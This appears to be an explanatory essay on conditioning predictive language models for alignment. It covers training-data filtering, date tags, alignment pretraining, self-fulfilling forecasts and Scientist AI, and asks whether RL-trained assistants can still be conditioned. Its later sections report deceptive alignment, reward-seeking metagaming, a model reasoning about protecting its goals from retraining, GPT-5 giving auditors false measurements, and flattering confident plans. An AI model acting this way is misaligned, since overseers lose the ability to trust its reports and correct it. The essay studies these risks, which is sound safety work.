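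Researchers have recently trained several models on date-limited text for other purposes, such as testing forecasts on a model that can't have read what happened next. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. They report reasonable performance on tests of language understanding.

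*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a collection of Polish text from before 1918, lists other examples. The Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens of text, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. ChronoGPT comes in yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. TiMaGPT comes in twelve versions with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, each only as large as the smallest GPT-2.

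Models this small are a long way from writing useful alignment research, and the training data for one with a 1913 cutoff contains nothing about computers. Its plans would probably rely on the technology of its time, such as horse-drawn carts for a bakery's deliveries. A user could describe the modern world in the prompt, but a description of modern AI would also make it possible again for the model to attribute text to an AI author. A model with a cutoff in the 2010s would miss much less, though the gap grows every year. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building collections of existing text now that are large and rich enough to train models well into the future.

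Text from after the cutoff can also get into the training data. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which describes chat versions of ChronoGPT, warns that some recorded publication dates are wrong. To check for leaks, the researchers asked models to name the next US president in a list. Versions with early cutoffs got every later president wrong, as they should. This test would reveal a large leak, but it could miss a few misdated articles about AI.

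Fine-tuning a modern model on old books is cheaper than training one from scratch, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a model of classical Chinese, doesn't count the result as having a historical cutoff. The fine-tuned model may write in a Victorian style, but its earlier training data still included text about AI.

### Removing what AIs wrote

A developer who needs a model with recent knowledge can keep recent text in the training data and remove only what AIs wrote. The model would then learn that AIs exist but that their writing never appears in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues hope that such a model would keep predicting only human authors, much as a model trained on footage from one camera predicts only what that camera can see.

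They also see several problems. If the filter misses any AI-written text, "never predict an AI" no longer fits the data. Suppose AIs write 20% of new text and the filter catches 95% of what they write. About one in 80 of the remaining texts is then by an AI. But the filter is likely to do worst on the best AI writing, which is what an ambitious condition selects for. If AIs wrote half of the most impressive papers and the filter catches only half of the AI-written ones, a third of the impressive papers left in the data are by AIs.

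Even a perfect filter for AI-written text may not train a model to discount AI authors, because nobody knows how models generalise from the way developers collected their data. A third problem, which Hubinger and colleagues consider perhaps the most serious, is that a manipulative AI could get people to write what it wants, and the filter would not remove what those people wrote.

A harmless version of this is already common. De Bie read a sample of mathematics papers, and in more than a third of them the authors said they had used AI for the mathematics itself. Filtering out such papers removes a large part of the newest mathematics from the training data, but keeping them means the model learns from AI work published under human names.

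### True dates and sources

The developer can instead keep all the text and tag each document with its true date and web address. A user then conditions on a tag, such as one for a reliable website in 2030. The tag is better evidence of the document's origin than a date typed into the article, because only the developer writes the tags.

Hubinger and colleagues cite a suggestion from McDonell and Reynolds to put the tags at random points in the text. The developer can then open a tag anywhere in a document and see which date and address the model fills in. If the tags also named the type of author, the same method would show how much probability the model assigns to an AI author.

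Hubinger and colleagues advise developers to commit publicly to using only genuine tags in training. A false tag in a prompt should do no harm as long as the model has learned to predict its training data rather than whatever people might type into it.

A model might not make predictions that fit a future date, since no document in its training data has one. In the experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, a year in the prompt changed the year the model stated but rarely the year its verb tenses implied. That model was given such dates only during fine-tuning. Date tags throughout the original training might work better because they would match real differences between old and new texts.

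Another way to teach a model to predict the future is to train it on documents in date order, so that it always predicts text later than anything it has already been trained on. Hubinger and colleagues note that if each step forward in time is short, the model is never trained to predict far ahead, but if the steps are long, it gets very few examples.

Neither method identifies the author, since a manipulative AI could publish on a reliable website too.

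### Labels for quality

Labels can also record how good a text is. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and others used automatic scores to mark pieces of training text as good or bad, and later prompted the model with the "good" label. This applies the decision transformer's method to text. Their models produced much less of the content that the scores penalised, such as toxic comments.

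Conditioning on a quality label can make an AI author more likely. Suppose AIs write 10% of the training text, and the scorer marks 30% of AI texts as good but only 10% of human texts. Prompting with the "good" label then raises the probability of an AI author from 10% to 25%. The label also reflects only the scorer's rating, so a text that fools the scorer gets the same label as one that deserves it.

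### Texts about well-behaved AIs

A developer can also accept that the model will sometimes predict an AI author, and try to make it predict a well-behaved one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, roughly ten times as many as TypewriterLM. The models differed only in their training text about AI.

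For one model, the researchers removed documents about AI, including stories about sinister machines such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9% of the text. For two others, they added documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. Language models wrote the added documents in many forms, including news articles, research papers and science fiction.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI assistant two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

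| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so 45% and 51% may mean only that a model's predictions didn't strongly favor either option. The drop to 9% is much clearer evidence, and it carried over to the new situations. Adding good examples also worked better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on no text about an AI facing such a choice lacks information about what is at stake.

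Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as chat assistants, including safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Even the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text. They think early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

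Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, and average scores on tests of ability fell by just 2 to 4 percentage points. But the method didn't prevent the emergent misalignment that training on bad examples can cause. The researchers also left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use, and their test, a choice between two written options, was simple.

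Documents about well-behaved AIs might also lower the simulation risk. In the experiment, they cut the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about eight. In the earlier example, with benign AIs at 1% and manipulative ones at 0.1%, manipulative AIs wrote 16% of the texts that met the condition. If the documents also made manipulative AIs eight times less likely, that share would fall to about 2%.

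People disagree about whether this would work in a far more capable model. Sceptics argue that today's data contain neither an aligned superintelligence nor a deceptive one, so adding documents won't predictably change how such a model weighs the two. Others reply that a model learns from its training text how common different characters are, including good and bad AIs, and that adding documents about good AIs makes the model treat them as more common. They also point out that today's models will help build the next ones, so how today's models behave matters even if the method fails in more capable ones.

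The experiment supports the second view for small models answering as an assistant, but it is weak evidence about how a much better predictor would explain an impossibly good paper. Such a predictor might notice that language models wrote the added documents at a developer's request, and treat them as evidence of what the developer wanted rather than of how AIs behave. Honest source tags would make the documents' origin obvious, and a filter for AI-written text would delete them, so a developer can't simply combine all of these remedies.

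### Predictions that change their own outcome

Suppose a baker asks a model whether a plan for a second shop will succeed, and the baker's bank also reads the forecast. If the forecast is below 50%, the bank refuses a loan and the plan has a 20% chance of success. Otherwise the bank lends the money and the plan has a 95% chance. Forecasts of 20% and 95% are both self-consistent, meaning that each is still correct after people have reacted to it.

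A predictor that picks the more accurate forecast will output 95%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a correct forecast of p has an expected score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 for 20% and about 0.05 for 95%.

If the baker's plan instead has a 5% chance of success without the loan and an 80% chance with it, the predictor picks 5%, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a probable success. The bank then refuses the loan, and the plan probably fails.

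The forecast with the best score may not even be honest. Suppose that an optimistic forecast attracts investors, so the chance of success is 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast. Only a forecast of 50% matches the chance it produces, and its expected score is 0.25. A forecast of 100% has a better expected score, 0.20, even though the predictor has correctly calculated that this forecast makes the chance of success 80%. A forecast of 0% also scores 0.20, because it makes failure 80% likely.

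A written plan can have the same effect. Suppose a baker reads a model's prediction of next year's newspaper article about the bakery. The article may come true because it describes a sound plan and the baker follows it, or because it is gloomy and the baker gives up.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a capable model that chooses predictions this way across many subjects. It would favour predictable futures, and they note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Readers would reject a plan that openly led to disaster, but the model could still choose a harmful future that looked good to them. Even a prediction that looks bad can come true because people act on it. If a model forecasts a fall in share prices, each investor is better off selling, though most would prefer that prices didn't fall.

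Training on old text doesn't determine whether a model will account for the effects of its own predictions. Those predictions never affected the text, so training neither rewards nor penalises doing so. According to *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, early tests suggested that GPT-3 simply predicted how people usually react to GPT-3's output. A stronger model might choose self-fulfilling predictions from among ordinary ones. The post considers this fairly safe because the predictions stay close to the base distribution, but it considers a direct search for self-consistent predictions more dangerous.

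### Forecasts that nobody reads

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward for accuracy only when nobody reads its answer. Before each question, a random device decides whether to seal the answer, which might happen one time in a hundred. The developers later compare the sealed answers with what happened and reward the accurate ones, so the oracle can't improve its score by influencing readers.

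The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Suppose a bank with no forecast lends half the time. In the reversed example, the plan's chance of success is then halfway between 5% and 80%, so the oracle predicts 42.5%. But if the bank reads this forecast, it refuses the loan and the real chance falls to 5%. The forecast is then wrong and has caused that outcome, even though the oracle didn't choose it. The oracle is more useful for questions such as what a group of researchers would have written without its help.

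Learning is also slow, because the oracle gets no feedback on 99 of every 100 answers, and the developers have to wait for the outcomes of the rest. Training a language model only on text that people wrote independently of it can give similar protection. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* lists two drawbacks. The developer can't train the model on people's ratings of its answers, and the model may be worse at predicting a future in which everybody uses it.

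Hubinger and colleagues also consider getting the same effect by conditioning. People would commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator produced a certain number, and the user would condition on that number. But if the number is unlikely, the model can assign more probability to tampering, and the people it predicts can suspect that they are in a simulation.

Sealing one model's answer doesn't help if other AIs in the predicted world can work out what that answer would have been and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore conclude that the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AIs, including benign ones. This requirement is stricter than excluding only manipulative AIs, so it is harder to find a condition that meets it without being too unlikely.

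### Predictors that ignore their influence

A more general solution would be a predictor that ignores how its predictions affect their own chances of coming true. Hubinger and colleagues call this property consequence-blindness, a term they take from *Underspecification of Oracle AI* by Hudson and others. A consequence-blind predictor would have no incentive to favor self-fulfilling predictions, no matter who reads its predictions.

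The property is hard to define because a prediction can influence many things, including the person who asked for it, other AIs that try to anticipate it, and the questions people ask next. Two models with similar training may also give similar answers. Even if neither causally influences the other, a model could then treat its own answer as evidence of the other's and choose a prediction that would be self-fulfilling if both made it.

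Consequence-blindness is just as hard to train for. A consequence-blind predictor and one that accounts for its influence make the same predictions about old text, so training on old text can't favour either. Hubinger and colleagues mention the possibility of a model that reasons only about what its answer causes, or one that also ignores its effects on other agents. But they consider it extremely difficult to control which kind of reasoning a predictor learns.

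Asking only about the past would help, since a prediction can't change what has already happened. But the model has to correctly identify the period as past, and it can still use its answer as evidence of what similar models output.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a predictor that would understand its own influence but have no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues developed the design in 2026. In its data, measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations count as facts, and almost everything else is recorded as a claim that a certain source made at a certain time. The model learns, for example, that the Flat Earth Society made a statement in 2025, and separately estimates whether the statement is true.

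Consequence-invariant training, as Bengio and colleagues call it, keeps the training data fixed throughout. Developers may not reward a version of the model, or choose between versions, based on what happens when people use it. If they later observe the effects of its predictions, they can use those observations only as data for a new training run.

They illustrate the idea with a counter that moves up or down one step at a time. For forecasts between 25% and 75%, the chance of an upward step equals the model's forecast. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a model could steer the counter to any number without being wrong.

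A consequence-invariant model has to treat up and down symmetrically, so any pull towards +10 comes with an equal pull towards −10, and the model can't bring the counter to +10 from every starting point. But it can still steer towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has.

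The model also has to predict how its own forecasts affect outcomes. In the first bakery example, a program could query the model for the chance of success if the announced forecast is 20%, and if it is 95%. The answers would be 20% and 95%, so both forecasts are self-consistent. The program then chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. It also withholds any answer whose release would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

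This moves the choice of outcome out of the predictor, but someone still has to make it. Hubinger and colleagues had objected that rewarding a predictor for bringing about desirable outcomes amounts to building an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept such an agent as long as its rules are visible. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) looks for a rule that would leave no discretion when several forecasts are self-consistent.

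### How strong the safety argument is

Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors that fit the training target about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful effects, and R to be tiny because serious harm requires many errors that fit together.

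In their example, a predictor checks a chatbot's messages, and 100 users are seriously harmed only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power −20,000.

Bengio and colleagues use independent errors only as an illustration, and real errors could be far from independent. A network that has learned one false rule, such as "friendly messages are harmless", could make all 10,000 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in a search would show that R is large, but finding none wouldn't prove that R is small.

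Much of the system also remains to be built. The 2026 paper lists requirements for sorting text into facts and claims but doesn't give a complete method. Its accuracy results assume ever more data and computing power. The design rules out starting from an existing language model, though Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one as an experiment.

Bengio founded the organisation LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build such a system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that work on it was still under way. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent checks.

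### What it changes about the author problem

If the design works, users could condition on facts as well as observations. In one version of the stolen diamond example, tampering with the camera accounted for 99.9% of the footage in which the diamond looked safe. A user of Scientist AI could condition on the diamond being in the vault, which would exclude all those cases. But this works only if the model takes the statement to mean that the diamond is there, not that people would believe it is. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved that problem.

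Users also wouldn't have to ask for a document, because a separate system could propose plans and the predictor would estimate how likely each one is to work or to cause harm. If the predictor estimates that a manipulative AI probably wrote a paper on alignment, it can report that probability, whereas a language model with the same estimate would write the misleading paper.

That protection depends on how people use the predictor. Bengio and colleagues note that its probabilities are enough to recover ordinary next-word prediction. Anyone who used them that way to generate "a full solution to the alignment problem" would face the same simulation risk as with a language model.

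## Whether models trained by reinforcement learning can still be conditioned this way

The proposals of 2022 and 2023 concern models trained to predict. The strongest models of 2026 are first trained this way, in a stage called pretraining, but developers then train them heavily by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores reflect people's judgements. After RL, a model may no longer predict what anybody would write, so conditioning may not describe what happens when somebody asks it for a plan.

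### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues discuss the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that RLHF only selects a condition on the pretrained predictor, and so changes the model less than it seems to. A trained assistant would still predict text, but only the kind selected by its training, such as conversations in which a polite expert answers correctly.

The main reason to think these models can still be conditioned is that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if it reaches its optimum, amounts to a Bayesian update of the original model. Hubinger and colleagues therefore count fine-tuning, like prompting, as a way to impose a condition. They think step-by-step reasoning is also consistent with this view. Writing out the steps divides a hard prediction into easier ones and makes it more likely that the author being predicted is a good reasoner. But a user who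 relies on the reasoning then has to trust whichever reasoner the model is predicting at each step.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* expresses less confidence in RLHF than in prompting. In practice, a developer can weaken the penalty, leave it out, or stop far from the optimum. RLHF also changes the training goal from prediction to satisfying human preferences, which matters for the paper's safety argument. The paper warns of deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other goal and behaves well in training only because that helps it later. It argues that this is most likely when the intended goal is complicated, because the model may come to understand the training before it has learned the right goal, or a simple goal of its own may be easier to learn. Prediction avoids much of this risk because predicting the next word is a far simpler goal than satisfying human preferences, and nearly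 all the difficulty lies in modelling the world.

A critic of the paper wasn't persuaded by the simplicity argument. A pure predictor has to represent exactly how its data was collected, and the critic saw no reason why that should be simpler than representing how a model's answers were rated. The critic found two other arguments more convincing, that a predictor knows less about its own situation and that it has less reason to plan beyond the next word. In the same discussion, the critic and a proponent both put the chance of deceptive alignment from pretraining alone at about 5%. The proponent had earlier given about 30% for a broader case that included heavier training after pretraining.

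Even if the hypothesis is true, a developer may not know which condition training has selected. Hubinger and colleagues warn that one reward can fit many conditions. For example, "a helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful" both give answers that people like. If both earn exactly the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities as they were after pretraining.

But small differences in reward can have large effects. Suppose the pretrained model considers the sincere AI 20 times as likely as the pretender, but raters prefer the pretender's answers in 60% of comparisons because it flatters them. In a common form of RLHF, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer, here log 1.5. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the pretender's relative odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises its probability from about 5% to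 74%.

### How much ability comes from prediction

The hypothesis was easier to accept when most of a model's ability seemed to come from pretraining, because later training then mostly selected among things the model could already do. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, still holds a version of this view, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other methods in use mostly harness the intelligence of a trained predictor. Pachocki proposes that laboratories set common limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

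Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure doesn't depend on the RL stage at all. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the figures behind the objection. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
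|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3. Scores also rose from 130 to 140.5 across three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Models like o3 also write out long reasoning before they answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

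Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured how well the pretrained versions of 19 open models, whose weights anyone can download, predicted recent text. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models that predicted equally well, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress at a fixed quality of prediction was therefore 52% as fast as overall progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

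The timing of progress also suggests that reinforcement learning matters. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The blogger suggests that large-scale training in reasoning caused both speed-ups, although others credit Anthropic's to AI help with programming.

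Pretraining still matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. But capability scores haven't sped up nearly as much, as 机器之心 notes in its account of the analysis. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists progress outside pretraining as one of the gaps in using perplexity as a measure.

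The premise of 2023 therefore holds only in a weaker form. All of these models start from a predictor, and about half of the recent progress in open models coincided with better prediction. But a better predictor is no longer reliably the more capable model, and a large share of progress now comes from sources other than better prediction.

### Bringing out an ability or adding one

A higher score after reinforcement learning doesn't by itself refute the conditioning hypothesis. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem in one of a thousand attempts, and training raises this to nine in ten. The model could already produce the solution, and training made it common, as conditioning on success would. A user could have found the same solution by drawing a few thousand samples from the pretrained model and checking each one.

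It is harder to describe reinforcement learning as conditioning on success when the task is long. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the pretrained model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It would complete the whole task about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe. Reinforcement learning can still teach the task if it rewards progress on shorter pieces first, and the trained model might then succeed almost every time. Formally, this could still be conditioning on success, because the successful sequence had a probability above zero under the pretrained model, but it takes 50 bits of selection, one for each step.

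At that strength, it makes little practical difference whether we call the result conditioning. Under the 1/p limit, a harmful side effect can become up to 10¹⁵ times as likely as before, so we can infer almost nothing about how often the trained model will do something harmful from how rarely people do it.

Whether training brings out an ability or adds one also affects whom the model is imitating. A pretrained model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts may be predicting a competent person when it succeeds. But no person wrote the reasoning that a model develops over millions of scored attempts, so it may not be imitating any particular human.

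### The assistant as a character

There is still good evidence that an assistant's general behaviour comes from characters the model learned in pretraining. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user interacts with something like a character in a story the model is writing.

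This is close to the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, with "the speaker is this kind of character" as the condition. The main difference is that training also refines the Assistant, which can leave it unlike any character in the original text.

Marks and colleagues take their evidence from assistants' behaviour, the way training in one area spreads to others, and studies of activity inside the networks. Assistants often appear to express frustration when they struggle with a task, although nobody trained them to do that. Anthropic says such human-like behaviour is the default and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it. Emergent misalignment also fits their view, since training on bad advice in one subject makes a malicious character more likely in all of them.

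If this account is right, the risk of predicting an AI author changes. Hubinger and colleagues wanted users to keep the model predicting people, but developers train today's assistants to present themselves as AIs. So the model predicts an AI author from the first word, however likely the request is, but it's uncertain what sort of AI that author is. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding good examples of AI characters to the training data, and the experiment by Tice and others in the previous section gives some reason to think this works.

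Hubinger and colleagues considered how an assistant could say it is an AI while still predicting only people. The model would predict one person who writes the answer and another who rewrites it as if an AI had written it. They were hopeful about finding a safe version, but recognized that this arrangement might be so unlikely that conditioning on it would lead the model to predict an AI instead. If developers instead train the model to say it is human, and it turns out to be an agent rather than a predictor, they will have taught it to lie.

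We don't yet know whether the character an assistant plays explains everything it does. Long training on scored tasks might give the network habits or goals that don't belong to any character, and these would be hard to notice if they only affected its behavior in unusual situations.

### Signs of reasoning about training

Some recent models reason about scoring and training, which an ordinary helpful expert would have no reason to do. OpenAI reports this behaviour, which it calls metagaming, in one of its own training runs. By the end of the RL stage aimed at capabilities, the model's written reasoning in some scenarios contained so much about tests and rewards that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model took the scenario to be an alignment evaluation. A model can also correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but wrongly conclude that obeying them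 will earn a higher score.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports a related finding from the safety organisation Apollo Research. In routine tests that didn't mention training or future models, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later versions. For example, it considered that a misaligned action now might be reinforced and become more common. The researchers hadn't tried to elicit this reasoning.

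Højmark and Newman describe cases in which GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect those. It would behave well while it thought it was in training, and pursue its own goals afterwards.

There are two plausible explanations. The first is that the model is playing a character. People have written a great deal about AIs that resist retraining, and a model that takes itself to be an AI in a test might reason as those AIs do. The second is that reinforcement learning produced the habit, because working out what a task rewards often leads to a higher score. Højmark and Newman's best guess is the second, that the reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during RL. Z.ai's training process is consistent with this. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company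 scaled up the previous version's fine-tuning recipe, including reinforcement learning, and applied it to a larger and more varied set of tasks.

They based their guess on transcripts of the finished model. To choose between the explanations, researchers would need to know when the reasoning appeared. If it was already common before reinforcement learning, the character is the better explanation. If it became more common as scores rose, the training is the better explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method that could help by measuring how much each kind of training pressure contributes to making a trait more common.

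### Whether a pure predictor can compete

A developer could avoid these problems by leaving out reinforcement learning and relying on carefully chosen conditions. That is only realistic if the resulting model is about as capable as one trained by reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues thought it could be, up to the level of the most capable people. An agent's usual advantage is that it can plan towards a goal, but a predictor can produce the same planning by predicting people who plan.

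They took two objections seriously. The first is that an agent may be better than a predictor at managing its own limited attention and computing time. They replied that a good predictor has to do this too, since it can't model the whole world to predict what will appear on a website tomorrow. But the predictor then contains a process that optimises something, and developers have to make sure it optimises the right thing. The second is that prediction wastes effort on trivia, such as which of two synonyms an author will choose. They expected this waste to be small, and suggested reducing it with conditions that settle the style and format in advance.

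The published figures suggest that the gap is larger than hoped. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. If that ratio held, matching o3's 22-point lead through prediction alone would require the loss to drop by about 0.06. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025, and at that pace the drop would have taken almost three years. At the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year, it would take about five months, although capability scores haven't kept up with the faster decline. Two models are too few to establish the ratio, but a developer who gave up reinforcement learning would have fallen well behind.

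The critic mentioned earlier argued that the proposal offers little unless the user knows what the prompt conditions the model on. In practice, people adjust a prompt until the outputs look better. Suppose a baker tries a thousand prompts and keeps the one whose plans seem most convincing. The baker doesn't know why that prompt works, and it may be because it makes the model predict what a gifted salesman would write. The baker has selected for approval, as reinforcement learning does, but by changing the prompt instead of the network.

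This seems right about the kind of selection, but the amount differs. Choosing the best of a thousand prompts applies about 10 bits of selection, leaves the network unchanged, and produces a prompt that anyone can read. Reinforcement learning can apply far more selection, and its result is spread across billions of parameters. A supporter of conditioning argued that if developers reward a model whenever an internal detector classifies it as truthful, the model may learn to satisfy the detector, while a pure predictor has no such incentive, even if it writes exactly the same text. Someone replied that we don't know what either model is optimising, and that talk of a trained model "fighting" its developers risks treating it as a person.

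The critic also thought that a model would need to detect that it is an AI to be useful, and that it might then start to write as badly as the AIs in its training data. In the critic's view, waiting for a larger predictor wouldn't help, because a much larger model is riskier than a smaller one trained to use all its abilities.

A defender of the proposal largely agreed about the models of the time but was arguing about later ones, which companies would build regardless of what anyone recommended. The defender expected more capable models to bring the problems of manipulated observations and self-fulfilling predictions, and RLHF to become riskier as deceptive alignment became more likely. Understanding how to condition a predictor would then be useful, even to people who never intended to rely on it.

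Newer figures from Anthropic give some support to using larger predictors. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. Automated audits gave the smallest a misalignment score of 3.19, and the scores fell to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 as the pretrained models became larger and stronger. Kaplan expects stronger pretrained models to generalise better from alignment training, and thinks the greater risk is to limit pretraining while letting RL grow. The evidence is preliminary, partly because the model with the lowest score was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

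### Asking a current assistant for a plan

Asking a current assistant "What plan would double my bakery's sales?" differs from giving a pretrained model a headline about a bakery that has already doubled its sales. The question doesn't state that anyone succeeded, so a good answer can take failures into account and doesn't have to explain an improbable success by luck, a new office park or a hidden AI. If the baker instead asks the assistant to continue a news article under that headline, most of the problems with conditioning on success return.

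Some of these problems remain even when the baker asks the assistant a direct question. Failed bakers are still underrepresented in the text the assistant learned from, and it can still treat its own earlier sentences as evidence. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming doesn't make up for the missing failures, because a scoring program can't open a second shop and wait a year to see whether it succeeds. The baker should therefore still ask how often each plan fails and in what circumstances it worked.

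The risk of a manipulative author now depends more on training than on how unlikely the requested outcome is, but the wording of the request still has some influence. In 2025, *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that goals stated in the developer's instructions significantly affected how deceptively GPT-5 behaved. In some tests, the model gave auditors false measurements to avoid a regulatory violation. A baker who writes that only doubling sales matters may therefore get worse advice than one who also mentions the savings, the staff and the law.

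The main new risk is a plan that would earn a high score without being good. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and Kaplan warns that a flaw in the rewards of even one can make a model more inclined to seek high scores. If raters preferred confident plans to candid ones in 60% of comparisons, the earlier arithmetic would make confident plans 58 times as likely relative to candid ones. The assistant would then tell the baker that a second shop will succeed, when it could have put the chance at one in ten.

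Such a plan can look the same as an honest one. Reading the assistant's reasoning helps the baker tell them apart if the reasoning mentions what a rater would like to hear. But Kaplan acknowledges that models can do more without written reasoning as their pretraining improves, and that one recent Claude model was better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. For a plan that puts the bakery's savings at risk, it is safer to check the claims against records of how other second shops did, and to try a market stall before signing a lease.
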